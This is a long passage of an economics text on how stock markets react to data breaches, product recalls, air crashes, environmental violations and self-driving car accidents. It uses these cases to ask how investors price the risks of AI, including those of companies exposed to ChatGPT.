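Target's data breach shows how hard it is to judge whether a single market reaction was the right size. Hackers took personal information about some 70 million of the retailer's customers in late 2013. When Target disclosed the breach, its shares fell 2.2%, reducing its market value by $890 million. According to Kamiya and colleagues, Target spent $100 million on better systems and reported $292 million in other costs of the breach, so investors seem to have allowed for a reputational loss of about $500 million. Over the next four quarters, however, operating profit fell by $1.59 billion. The first day's fall in market value was too small if the breach caused even two thirds of that decline in profit, but it may have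 been too large if most of the decline had other causes.

Neither figure includes what the breach cost the customers. If each of the 70 million lost $15 worth of time replacing cards and checking statements, the total was over $1 billion, more than the shareholders lost that day. Acquisti and colleagues describe this as an external cost that companies may leave out when they assess the risk. Customers can't easily correct this by switching companies, because they rarely know how well a company protects their data. ChoicePoint, a data broker, sold reports about people who had never dealt with it and so had no business to withdraw. After it let criminals obtain more than 163,000 of these reports, its shares fell from about $46 to $38 in a few weeks, then returned to their earlier price within a year.

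### Breaches that companies withhold

All these averages leave out unreported breaches. In Dye's model of disclosure, managers with bad news can hide among managers who have none, and they gain most by hiding the worst news. Suppose investors mark every silent company down by 1% in case it is concealing a breach. A manager then does better to disclose a breach that would cost shareholders 0.5% but to hide one that would cost them 5%. With 80 small breaches and 20 large ones, the true average loss is 1.4%, but a researcher who sees only the disclosed breaches will never find a loss above 0.5%.

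Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) tested this by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Kamiya and colleagues explain that the study's data came from two databases that include attacks in which no personal information was lost. US states' breach-notification laws don't cover those attacks, so managers have more freedom to stay silent about them. Share prices fell further when outsiders revealed a withheld attack than when companies disclosed one themselves, as the model predicts.

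A larger fall can have other causes. Outsiders are more likely to discover a severe attack than a trivial one, so the withheld attacks that come to light would be worse than average even if managers chose what to hide at random. Investors who learn of a cover-up may also lower their opinion of the management, so part of the fall may be a reaction to the concealment. Attacks that nobody ever revealed are missing from both groups.

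*The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) studied 77 breaches between 2004 and 2006 and found worse market reactions when companies were less forthcoming about the details. Investors may punish evasiveness, which would encourage openness. But companies with the most to hide also have the most reason to be vague, so investors may have guessed that the vaguer companies had more to hide.

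The direction of the bias is clearer than its cause. If companies conceal the worst breaches, studies of disclosed breaches understate what security failures cost shareholders. The shares of a company with a hidden breach are also overpriced.

### From data breaches to AI security

The 1.09% loss that Kamiya and colleagues found is probably the best available guide for an AI system that leaks customers' financial records. Customers have little reason to care whether a thief got their card number from a database or a chatbot, and the company owes them the same refunds.

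Other attacks on AI systems have no close counterpart in these samples. An attacker might plant false information that an AI system then repeats to customers, or steal a model from its developer. Neither attack has to expose personal data. The finding that breaches without financial information had no significant effect on share prices is a poor guide to these attacks. Rivals could use a stolen model to sell what its developer spent billions to build, whereas a retailer that loses its customer list still has its business. Companies might also find these attacks easier to keep secret, so the disclosed cases could be unrepresentative.

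Investors also have less experience with attacks on AI systems than with breaches. Gordon and colleagues thought that investors had grown calmer about breaches because they had watched companies survive them. Similar calm about AI would be justified only if companies survive attacks on AI systems equally well, and a long run of small incidents is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

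The biggest difference between AI risk and an ordinary breach is that many companies may rely on the same model. In the usual breach study, one company loses its own customers' data, and its share price reflects most of shareholders' total losses. Even then, Kamiya and colleagues found that shares of rivals in the same industry also lost an average of 0.37% over the three days around an attack, perhaps because investors realised that those companies were vulnerable too.

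Suppose instead that a flaw in one developer's model costs 1,000 listed companies that use it, each worth $10 billion, $10 million apiece. Their shareholders lose $10 billion in total. If contracts limit the developer's liability to $500 million, its own share price reflects only a twentieth of the total loss. An event study of the developer's shares would badly understate the damage, even if investors priced every company correctly.

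Studying the customers instead wouldn't help much. Each loses 0.1% of its value, but they all lose it on the same day, so 1,000 companies count as little more than one observation. If a portfolio of their shares has daily noise of 0.5%, the three-day standard error is 0.87%, almost nine times the loss. The developer may not lose many customers either, because a company that has built its operations around one model can't replace it as quickly as a shopper can change stores.

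Researchers could learn more from such an event by comparing companies that used the flawed model with similar companies that used a different one. This would remove the effect of anything that moved both groups' share prices that day. They would need to know which supplier each company relied on, and to check how often the two groups' returns had diverged on days without news.

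## Event studies of product recalls and accidents

Data breaches can lose people money and privacy, but unsafe cars, drugs and aircraft can kill them. Since the 1980s, economists have used event studies to test whether share prices fall enough after recalls and accidents to deter companies from selling unsafe products. If so, regulators could leave much of the deterrence to investors, and perhaps do the same for AI.

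### Car recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, made the best-known case that the market penalizes recalls heavily. In both the drug and car recalls they studied, shareholders lost much more than it cost to destroy or repair the defective products. The car sample covered 116 major recalls by General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The average abnormal return was −0.81% from the day before the announcement to the day after. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, put the shareholders' loss at nearly seven times the direct costs of the recall.

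The result for cars soon looked weaker. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reanalyzed the recalls from 1975 to 1981. Many were so close together that the effects of one could overlap with the event window or estimation period of the next. After reclassifying some of the data and keeping only recalls at least 120 days apart, they had 29 of the original 63. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, reports that the average CAR[-5,+5] shrank from a highly significant −2.48% to an insignificant −0.31%, and that competitors' losses were no longer significant.

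A sample of 29 is too small to show that recalls cost shareholders nothing. If the carmakers' daily noise was 1.5%, the average eleven-day return has a standard error of about 0.9%, so the new result is compatible with a true loss of 0.81%. But the corrections also reduced the estimate itself by seven eighths, which a loss of statistical power alone doesn't explain.

Marcus and Bromiley ran their own test on 119 recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. The companies' shares lost 0.72% over the announcement day and the day before, then gained 0.89% on the fifth and sixth days afterwards. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) kept only the 91 major recalls with no warning in the Wall Street Journal during the previous year. They found that shares lost 0.64% over the same two days and rebounded 1.11% about a week later. They suggested that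 investors may overreact to dramatic bad news and then correct themselves.

The evidence for the rebound is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Most of the rebound came on the sixth day, and the two samples overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The method also compares each share's return with its own past average, without subtracting the market's movement. With 91 recalls, one share that jumped 30% on the sixth day would have raised the average by a third of a percentage point, and Chrysler was close to bankruptcy during part of the period.

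Stephan's own sample is larger and more recent, with 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. The average CAR[-2,+2] was +0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5% to +0.6%. Stephan suggests that investors have come to expect recalls and that companies have learned to manage them. However, the study takes its recall dates from the regulator's records, so it would have missed any reaction to earlier press reports.

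| Study | Car recalls | Window | Average CAR | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116, 1967–1981 | [-1,+1] | −0.81% | Yes |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, 1975–1981 | [-5,+5] | −2.48% | Yes |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29, 1975–1981 | [-5,+5] | −0.31% | No |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119, selected years, 1967–1983 | [-1,0] | −0.72% | Yes |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 without warning, same years | [-1,0] | −0.64% | Yes |
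| Stephan | 201 large recalls, 1980–2016 | [-2,+2] | +0.06% | No |

A typical major recall in the 1970s probably cost shareholders 0.5 to 1 percent of their shares' value in the first few days. It is much less clear whether the loss lasted or whether recalls still cause one.

### Whether the loss was large enough to deter

A loss deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by selling the unsafe product. Bromiley and Marcus compared the two for a carmaker that sells 1.5 million defective small cars, using figures from Ford's Pinto. Ford had rushed the Pinto to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43, with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a crash. The amounts are in 1981 dollars.

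| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the tank ($11 to $23 a car) | $16.5m | $34.5m |
| Profit from launching earlier | $12.4m | $20.1m |
| Compensation and legal costs | −$23.6m | −$33.6m |
| Net gain if there is no recall | $5.3m | $21.0m |

Ford was worth about $4.2 billion, so a fall of 0.64% would have cost shareholders $27 million. The defective car is profitable unless the chance of a recall is above 20% on the low estimate, or almost 80% on the high estimate. The real chance was probably lower than either. Between 1981 and 1987, the US car safety regulator asked for 29 recalls, and only seven of its requests led to any recall.

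The weak point of this calculation is the $27 million loss. It comes from an average over recalls that were mostly far smaller than 1.5 million cars, and it is less than the lowest estimate of the direct cost of a recall that size, $33.8 million. If shareholders lost seven times that direct cost, or $237 million, a 2% chance of a recall would cancel out the low estimate of the gain and a 9% chance would cancel out the high one. Whether the market deterred unsafe cars depends heavily on the ratio of shareholder losses to direct costs, which Hoffer and colleagues called into question.

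The calculation also counts the harm to the Pinto's victims only as the amount Ford paid them. An official investigation in 1978 linked 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries to the car. If preventing a death is worth $2 million, the deaths alone cost $54 million, which is about the most Ford could have gained, before legal costs, by not changing the fuel tank.

Bromiley and Marcus also argue that recalls hurt share prices mainly when regulators are strict. They found a significant loss only in 1977 and 1978, when the regulator enforced the rules vigorously. But the average two-day loss was 1.5% in those years and 1.0% in the lax years of 1982 and 1983, a difference well within the margin of error. In Marcus and Bromiley's sample, the loss was larger in the lax years (0.9%) than in the strict ones (0.7%).

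Their stronger point is that a manager who remembers a handful of recalls couldn't tell from them that investors disliked recalls at all. The share price rose with about 40% of the 91 recalls, and on 64% of the announcement days the Wall Street Journal carried other stories about the same company. A Ford finance executive noticed similarly confusing price moves after other news. The share price fell on the day a court acquitted the company in a Pinto case and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and cut its dividend.

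Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, asks how large the reputational loss would need to be. In the model, a company chooses how much effort x to put into quality, and more effort makes a defect less likely. The cost of effort is x²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Customers pay before they can judge quality. When a defect appears, the company pays compensation of c, and its value falls from v to k, the value of a new company with no record. The company's best choice of effort is

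x = (v − k) + c

which is everything it loses if there is a defect. The efficient choice is

x = p + c

where p is the price customers put on a unit of quality. A company that secretly makes a better product can't charge more for it, so fear of losing its reputation has to take the place of the missing reward p.

Jovanovic estimates that in the transport equipment industry between 1978 and 2007, reputation made up 8.3% of the average company's value and the market delivered only 26% of the possible welfare. Together, taxing each recall at about 60% of the average company's value and subsidizing production would restore efficient effort.

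These estimates use a reading of Jarrell and Peltzman in which shareholders lose twelve times the direct costs, instead of nearly seven. If the true ratio is lower, as the later studies suggest, reputation gives companies even less reason to be careful. The model also assumes that every victim is a customer and receives full compensation, so it leaves out pedestrians and other drivers.

Recalls may improve safety even if share prices don't react to them. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, followed 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later. Better reliability explained part of the improvement, which suggests that companies learned from the defects they had to repair. But some improvement would happen anyway, because a more normal year tends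 to follow an unusually bad one.

### Air crashes and medical devices

Airlines insure themselves against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against passengers' reluctance to fly with them afterwards. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found little or no fall in demand after crashes that happened before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, and only weak signs of a fall after later crashes.

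The average crash reduced the airline's stock market value by $4.5 million, or about 1%. This loss was statistically significant but far smaller than the harm. If a crash kills 100 people and preventing a death is worth $2 million, the deaths cost $200 million, more than 40 times the shareholders' loss. Insurers compensate many of the families and can later raise the airline's premiums, but if investors had expected much higher premiums, the shares would have fallen further.

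The average also mixes crashes that the airline could have prevented with others that it couldn't. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) separated the two and found that airlines lost a significant amount of market value when their own errors had caused the crash, but not when they weren't at fault. Share prices should behave this way if investors treat a crash as evidence about the airline. A pilot's mistake may point to poor training, which makes another crash more likely, whereas a fault in the aircraft reflects more on its manufacturer. Investigators often take a year or more to assign blame, so investors must have relied on early reports.

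Fault is harder to judge when an AI system is involved. If a bank's chatbot gives ruinous advice, the cause could be the developer's model, the bank's instructions to it or the bank's records. Investors who can't tell which may split the loss in market value between the two companies, so neither has the full incentive to prevent such errors.

Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces and airline safety* also found large movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to the use of airline shares as short-term investments and concluded that the cost gave airlines no direct motive to be safer. The penalty can still deter carelessness, even if traders impose it for the wrong reasons, as long as it is larger for careless airlines, and Mitchell and Maloney's results suggest that it was.

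Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, found no significant market penalty for the average recall. Many medical device recalls are minor, so the average could show no significant penalty even if investors reacted to serious ones. Patients also have little power to punish the manufacturer, because doctors and hospitals usually choose the device and someone with a faulty implant can't easily switch brands.

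### Customers can leave, strangers cannot

Pollution cases show most clearly what happens when the victims aren't customers. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) compared the fall in firms' market value after violations with the resulting fines, damages and clean-up costs. A summary of the paper by Mirova, an asset manager, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The researchers measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report and found records of fines for 148 of the violations.

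The companies lost a significant amount of market value, but the loss was about the same size as their legal penalties, and larger penalties went with larger falls. Investors expected the violations to lead to legal costs but didn't expect customers to leave. For example, if a company worth $10 billion lost 1% of its value, or $100 million, it could expect to pay roughly $100 million in legal costs, so little of the fall would be reputational loss.

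Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and then repeated the test on newer cases. Share prices fell less than in the earlier cases, and the average reputational loss was again statistically insignificant. Some average loss is still possible, since two-day returns are noisy and courts may set the penalties years later, but the same result in two periods makes a large one unlikely.

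For fraud against investors, by contrast, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) attributes about two thirds of the fall in market value to reputational loss, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Penalties therefore made up around 9% of the fall, and most of the remaining quarter was the removal of the false value that the fraudulent accounts had created. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) also found that reputational loss made up most of the cost of frauds, including frauds against customers.

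| Harm | Main victims | Shareholders' loss |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts | Investors | Reputational loss over 7.5 times the legal penalties |
| Defective cars | Customers, other road users | Disputed, from almost nothing to seven or twelve times the direct costs |
| Air crashes | Customers | Significant, but small compared with the harm |
| Environmental violations | Mostly neighbours and the public | About equal to the legal penalties |

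The difference depends on what the victims can do next. Investors who discover false accounts demand a higher return before they lend to the company or buy its shares, and suppliers may ask for payment in advance. Customers who discover a fraud can buy elsewhere. People who live downstream of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from its owner, but they can sue, complain to a regulator or try to persuade the factory's customers to care.

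The air crashes show that customers' ability to leave isn't enough to cause a large reputational loss. Passengers can usually switch airlines, but they will do so only if they believe another airline is safer. A company suffers a large reputational loss when its misconduct leads its trading partners to expect a worse deal from it than from a competitor. Dumping waste may lead them to expect a better deal, since it keeps the company's costs down.

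For the same reasons, the market can give an AI developer a strong motive to make its model accurate for paying customers and a weak one to stop criminals from using it against strangers. Legal penalties could strengthen the weaker motive. Wehrly, in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, gives the standard rule that the expected total penalty, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm. If pollution does $10 million of damage and the polluter has a one in four chance of getting caught, the total penalty should be $40 million. A polluter that loses no customers would have to pay all of it in fines and damages.

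Actual penalties seem to follow no such rule. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution study, could explain very little of why some violations led to larger penalties than others. There is also some evidence that the law does least for the victims whom the market protects least. *Which Corporate Victims Get Justice?* (Admati and Buchak, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that even among the most newsworthy corporate harms, US law provides redress considerably more often when the victims are shareholders. If that holds up, strangers harmed by an AI system would have weak protection from both the law and the market.

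### Recalls by software update

Automated driving is the closest existing case to a dangerous AI product failure, because it falls under established car recall law and its software can injure both customers and other people. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla sent the new software over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a garage as they would in a traditional recall.

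Such a recall has almost no direct cost, so comparing that cost with shareholders' losses, as Jarrell and Peltzman did, is no longer very informative. If sending an update costs $1 million and a company worth $700 billion loses 0.01% of its value, the loss is 70 times the direct cost but far too small for an event study to detect. Any reaction that researchers find must come from what investors learn about the product from the recall, such as the chance of lawsuits or stricter rules.

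Tesla's share price reactions to two recalls in 2023 are inconclusive. The shares fell 5.7% on the day in February when the recall of about 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software became public, but rose about 1% on the day of the December recall, which covered more than five times as many cars. The overall market moved in the same direction as Tesla on both days. If Tesla's market-adjusted returns have a daily standard deviation of 3%, which is plausible, neither reaction would be statistically significant.

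Software also makes a recall harder to define. *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) notes that many terms are used for recalls and similar corrections, so a researcher who searches only for "recall" will miss some of them. Most AI products have no recall system. A chatbot developer can change a dangerous behaviour overnight without announcing a defect, in which case investors have nothing to react to.

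### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

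Nobody can run an ordinary event study of this crash, because Uber didn't list its shares until May 2019. The closest substitute for a share price is Toyota's $500 million investment in Uber in August 2018, at a reported valuation of $72 billion. The investment suggests investors didn't think the death had severely damaged the company, but it can't show how much more Toyota might have paid if the crash hadn't happened. Uber's main business was ride-hailing with human drivers, and its customers had little reason to stop using it because of a test car.

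The self-driving programme fared worse. Uber stopped testing on public roads, Arizona's governor withdrew permission to test there, and the company closed its operation in the state. It resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018. Two years later it handed the unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The programme was also losing a lot of money, so the crash was not the only reason to give it up.

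On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

GM's shares were publicly traded, but an event study using daily returns cannot isolate the effect of the Cruise crash on them. Early reports focused on the first collision, and Cruise's public account left out the dragging, so investors learned about the worst part only later. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of withholding information. On the same day, GM reported quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, which the union then extended to one of GM's most profitable factories.

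Even with a cleaner event date, an event study might not have detected a loss. GM was worth about $40 billion. If the noise in its daily returns was 2%, the three-day loss would have had to exceed 6.8%, or $2.7 billion, to be statistically significant. Investors could therefore have written off $2 billion of Cruise's value without producing a significant result.

The fines were much smaller, totaling about 0.005% of GM's value. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal car safety regulator, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report about the crash, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. It also paid the injured woman a settlement, reportedly $8 million to $12 million.

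The loss of the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations within days and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. On November 29, GM said it would spend much less on Cruise and announced a $10 billion share buyback, and GM's shares rose by more than 9%. The buyback probably explains most of the rise, but the reaction gives little reason to think that investors wanted GM to spend more on repairing the programme.

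GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash can't account for the whole loss. The injured woman wasn't a Cruise customer, so she had no business to take elsewhere, but the state could revoke the permits Cruise needed to operate. Regulators rarely have that power over a chatbot.

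## Portfolio, option and insurance evidence on how AI gains and risks are priced

Studies of how share prices react to breaches, recalls and crashes miss any discount investors had already applied because a company's AI looked dangerous. Researchers can look for such discounts by grouping many companies by how much AI they use or how well they manage risk, then comparing how each group's shares reacted to news about AI and what they returned over the following months.

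A risk that investors price should move these two measures in opposite directions. Suppose a company earns $10 a share every year and investors require a return of 8%, so they pay $125 a share. If they start to see the company as riskier and require 10%, the price drops to $100 at once. Anyone who buys at $100 then earns 10% a year, and the extra 2 percentage points are the premium for the added risk. But shares also earn high returns when a company does better than investors expected, and a few years of data are rarely enough to tell the two explanations apart.

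### Gains for companies exposed to AI

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, tested whether investors favoured companies whose staff do work that ChatGPT could speed up. They had a language model judge whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks without lowering quality. They turned the answers into a score for each occupation and then, using public employee profiles such as those on LinkedIn, for each company. Mirova's summary of the paper, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, gives the sample as 2,518 firms.

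In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by more than 0.4% a day. In a later version of their paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the total gain at 5%. By the end of March 2023, the gap exceeded 9%.

If investors had already priced in these gains, later adoption announcements would have added little to share prices. The gains also depended on the kind of work a company's staff did, not on whether it had deployed AI, so managers couldn't have increased them by deploying it faster.

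The gains varied widely by industry. Finance shares fell overall, although the more exposed companies did much better than the less exposed ones. In real estate and leasing, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to replace them.

The date is also poorly suited to an event study. On November 30 the S&P 500 rose 3.1% after the US Federal Reserve chair signalled smaller interest rate rises. The more exposed companies tended to have high market values relative to their assets, and such companies' shares often react strongly to interest rates.

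Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to track weekly growth in AI use over a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated how closely each company's share price moved with that growth. The fifth of companies with the highest sensitivity went on to outperform the fifth with the lowest by 0.604 percentage points a week. Without the weeks when leading developers released new models, the gap was 0.343 points.

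A gap of 0.604 points a week is 31 points a year before compounding. That is too large to be an ordinary risk premium, since the stock market has historically returned about 5 to 8 points a year more than safe government debt. Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may have been revising their views about which companies AI would help or displace, and they warn that the sample covers an early, fast-moving period. If investors repeatedly raised their estimates of what AI was worth to some companies, they had underpriced AI's gains for those companies.

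AI can also make a company's shares riskier even without an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) uses employee résumés to measure how much US companies invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a 0.05 increase in b, the sensitivity to the market index that event studies also use. If investors demand 5 percentage points of extra return a year for a b of 1, they would demand another 0.25 points for that increase. This would lower the price of a share valued at 20 times earnings, with no expected growth, by almost 5%.

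The true discount is probably smaller, because most of the added sensitivity appeared on the market's better days, when b rose by 0.08, compared with 0.04 on its worse days. Investors are much less concerned about extra sensitivity when the market is rising than when it is falling. The total volatility of these companies' shares didn't change significantly.

Investors may also price the prospect of regulation into AI companies' shares. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured companies' exposure to AI by how much managers and analysts discussed it on conference calls. In the ten trading days after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed fifth of companies returned 1.49 percentage points more than the least exposed fifth. In the ten days after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, the most exposed fifth returned 1.84 points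 less, mainly because of large companies.

Investors may have expected the order to make companies pay for precautions they would otherwise have skipped. But the S&P 500 rose about 6% over those ten days, so a modest error in b could produce the whole gap.

Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, used stock prices to identify days when the shares of major US AI companies became volatile together while other industries stayed calmer. These shocks coincided with acquisitions, product launches, new versions and regulation. The study doesn't list accidents among these events, although few AI accidents before 2025 were serious enough to threaten a whole industry.

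### A model of AI accidents and share prices

The strongest direct evidence that investors price the risk of AI accidents comes from Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*. In their model, a company's chance of an incident, such as a data leak or a discrimination lawsuit, is

p = p0 + ηz(1 − s)²

Here p0 is the chance of an incident without AI, z is how much AI the company uses, and s is how well it manages risk, with z and s both between 0 and 1. The parameter η (eta) measures how dangerous AI is when a company manages risk badly. The square means that better risk management helps most at the companies that manage risk worst. The table shows the chance of an incident if p0 is 1% and η is 10%.

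| Quality of risk management (s) | Light AI user (z = 0.2) | Heavy AI user (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

A heavy user that raises s from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts its risk by 3.9 percentage points, but raising s again to 0.8 cuts it by only 2.1 points. Each increase reduces a light user's risk by much less.

Poor management also makes each incident more expensive. If L is the average loss from an incident, π the profit in a year without one, and r the return that investors require for ordinary risk, the company's value is

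V = (π − pL)/(r + λ)

The term λ is a premium for the risk of a rare, large loss, and it is proportional to pL². Careless companies therefore lose value because investors both expect lower profits from them and demand a higher return.

Suppose two heavy AI users each earn $100 million in a normal year, and r is 8%. The careless one has an s of 0.2 and would lose $130 million in an incident, while the careful one has an s of 0.8 and would lose $70 million. Even before any incident, expected losses alone make the careless company worth $108 million less than the careful one. If the careless company also has to offer a premium of 0.5 points, the careful company's premium is 0.03 points, and the gap in value grows to $170 million.

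The premium is the most debatable part of the model. An investor with equal stakes in 1,000 companies loses only 0.01% of the portfolio when one of them falls 10%, and so has little reason to demand extra return for one company's accidents. A premium makes more sense if a flaw in a widely used AI system could hurt hundreds of companies at once, but the model treats accidents as specific to each firm. It also leaves out losses to other people, so share prices would omit those costs even if the model described investors perfectly.

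### Poorly rated companies after ChatGPT's release

Ceccarelli and Wang treat ChatGPT's release as the moment when investors noticed both the promise and the dangers of generative AI. They measured companies' risk management using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release, issued by MSCI, an agency that sells such ratings to investors. They left out technology companies, so the sample consists mainly of AI adopters.

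Over the 12 trading days starting the day before the release, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 1.11 percentage points higher. The worst-rated fifth of companies returned 2.29 percentage points less than the middle fifth. The best-rated fifth did not do significantly better than the middle fifth, which is consistent with investors penalising the worst risks rather than rewarding good companies in general.

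They then singled out the 17% of companies that were above the median on three measures of AI exposure: growth in AI-skilled staff, the share of work that AI could do, and the amount of useful data. Among the other companies, the worst-rated fifth trailed better-rated ones by an insignificant 0.45 points. Among the AI-exposed companies, the gap was 4.79 points larger, at 5.2 points.

If these gaps reflect the price of risk, a $10 billion company could have gained $229 million by moving from the worst-rated fifth to the middle, but nothing significant by moving from the middle to the top. A manager who followed the share price would have had good reason to avoid the worst practices but little reason to do much better than average.

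The result depends on the length of the window. The table shows the extra return for each additional point of ESG rating on MSCI's ten-point scale, after controlling for AI exposure. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of 1.96 or more is significant.

| Window | Extra return per rating point | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| [-1,+1] | 0.23 points | 1.2 |
| [-1,+3] | 0.38 points | 1.7 |
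| [-1,+5] | 0.52 points | 2.1 |
| [-1,+10] | 0.80 points | 2.8 |
| [-1,+15] | 0.75 points | 2.7 |

Investors may have needed several days to grasp what ChatGPT meant, but the 12-day window also includes the Federal Reserve chair's speech on November 30, new US inflation figures on December 13 and an interest rate rise on December 14. Controls for company size, debt, profitability, industry and market sensitivity reduce but do not eliminate the risk that poorly rated companies were reacting to this news.

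The result passed Cohn and colleagues' test for false positives in such comparisons, with a p-value of about 0.01. The relationship between ratings and returns was therefore unusually strong in those two weeks, but the test can't show which of the period's news caused it.

ESG ratings may also not measure the right thing. An agency rating a retailer in October 2022 was unlikely to be assessing how the retailer would test a chatbot. The ratings do contain some relevant information, since an extra point was associated with about a 1 percentage point lower chance of a cyberattack or data breach in 2023 and 2024. S&P's ratings also produced a significant result. A third agency's ratings, from Sustainalytics, produced a result in the same direction, but it wasn't significant on its own.

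Of the rating's components, only the social score mattered, and its effect was concentrated among AI-exposed companies. Within the social score, a privacy and data security score one standard deviation lower was associated with a return 2.2 points lower. This suggests that investors were thinking about AI security risk, particularly leaks that would cost the company money. It is weaker evidence that they priced AI safety risks that harm third parties.

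The 5.2-point gap looks too large for data leaks alone to explain. Kamiya and colleagues found an average loss of 1.09% when financial data was stolen. At that rate, investors would have had to expect almost five additional breaches at each poorly rated, AI-exposed company, or a small chance of something far worse. The estimate also rests on few companies. If ratings were spread evenly, about 40 would have been both AI-exposed and in the worst-rated fifth.

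### Options, profit forecasts and Altman's dismissal

Researchers can use option prices to check whether investors feared a crash. A put option lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall. Puts that pay out only after a very large fall become relatively expensive when investors worry about a crash.

Ceccarelli and Wang found that between November and December 2022, such protection became more expensive at poorly rated companies relative to well-rated ones. A rating one standard deviation lower was associated with an extra rise equal to about 3% of the usual difference in cost between crash protection and ordinary protection. This result was significant only at the 10% level. A related measure, the skewness implied by option prices, also showed investors putting more weight on large falls, and that result was significant at the 5% level.

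Neither effect was significantly larger at AI-exposed companies. Ceccarelli and Wang say that option data are noisy and cover fewer companies, and that investors may have become more worried about all companies with weak risk management. That is possible, but then the option prices show only that investors saw poorly rated companies as riskier that December, not that AI was the reason.

Analysts didn't cut their profit forecasts more for poorly rated companies, whether for one year ahead, five years ahead or long-term growth. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that share prices fell because investors demanded a higher return, not because they expected lower profits. But analysts may leave rare accidents out of their forecasts. If the chance of an accident that wipes out a year's profit rises by one percentage point, expected profit falls by 1%, but the most likely profit doesn't change.

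A second event gives some independent support. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and press reports linked the decision to disputes over safety. Over four trading days, companies rated one standard deviation higher had returns 0.47 percentage points higher, and the relationship was significantly stronger among AI-exposed companies. The worst-rated fifth trailed the middle by 0.81 percentage points, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

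Altman's dismissal had less to do with AI's capabilities, so hopes of higher productivity are a less likely explanation. However, it may not have been bad news about safety, because investors who thought Altman was moving too fast might have found it reassuring. It also threatened OpenAI's future. Many adopters used OpenAI's models, and poorly managed companies may have been less prepared to switch supplier.

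### The gain of 55% over the next two years

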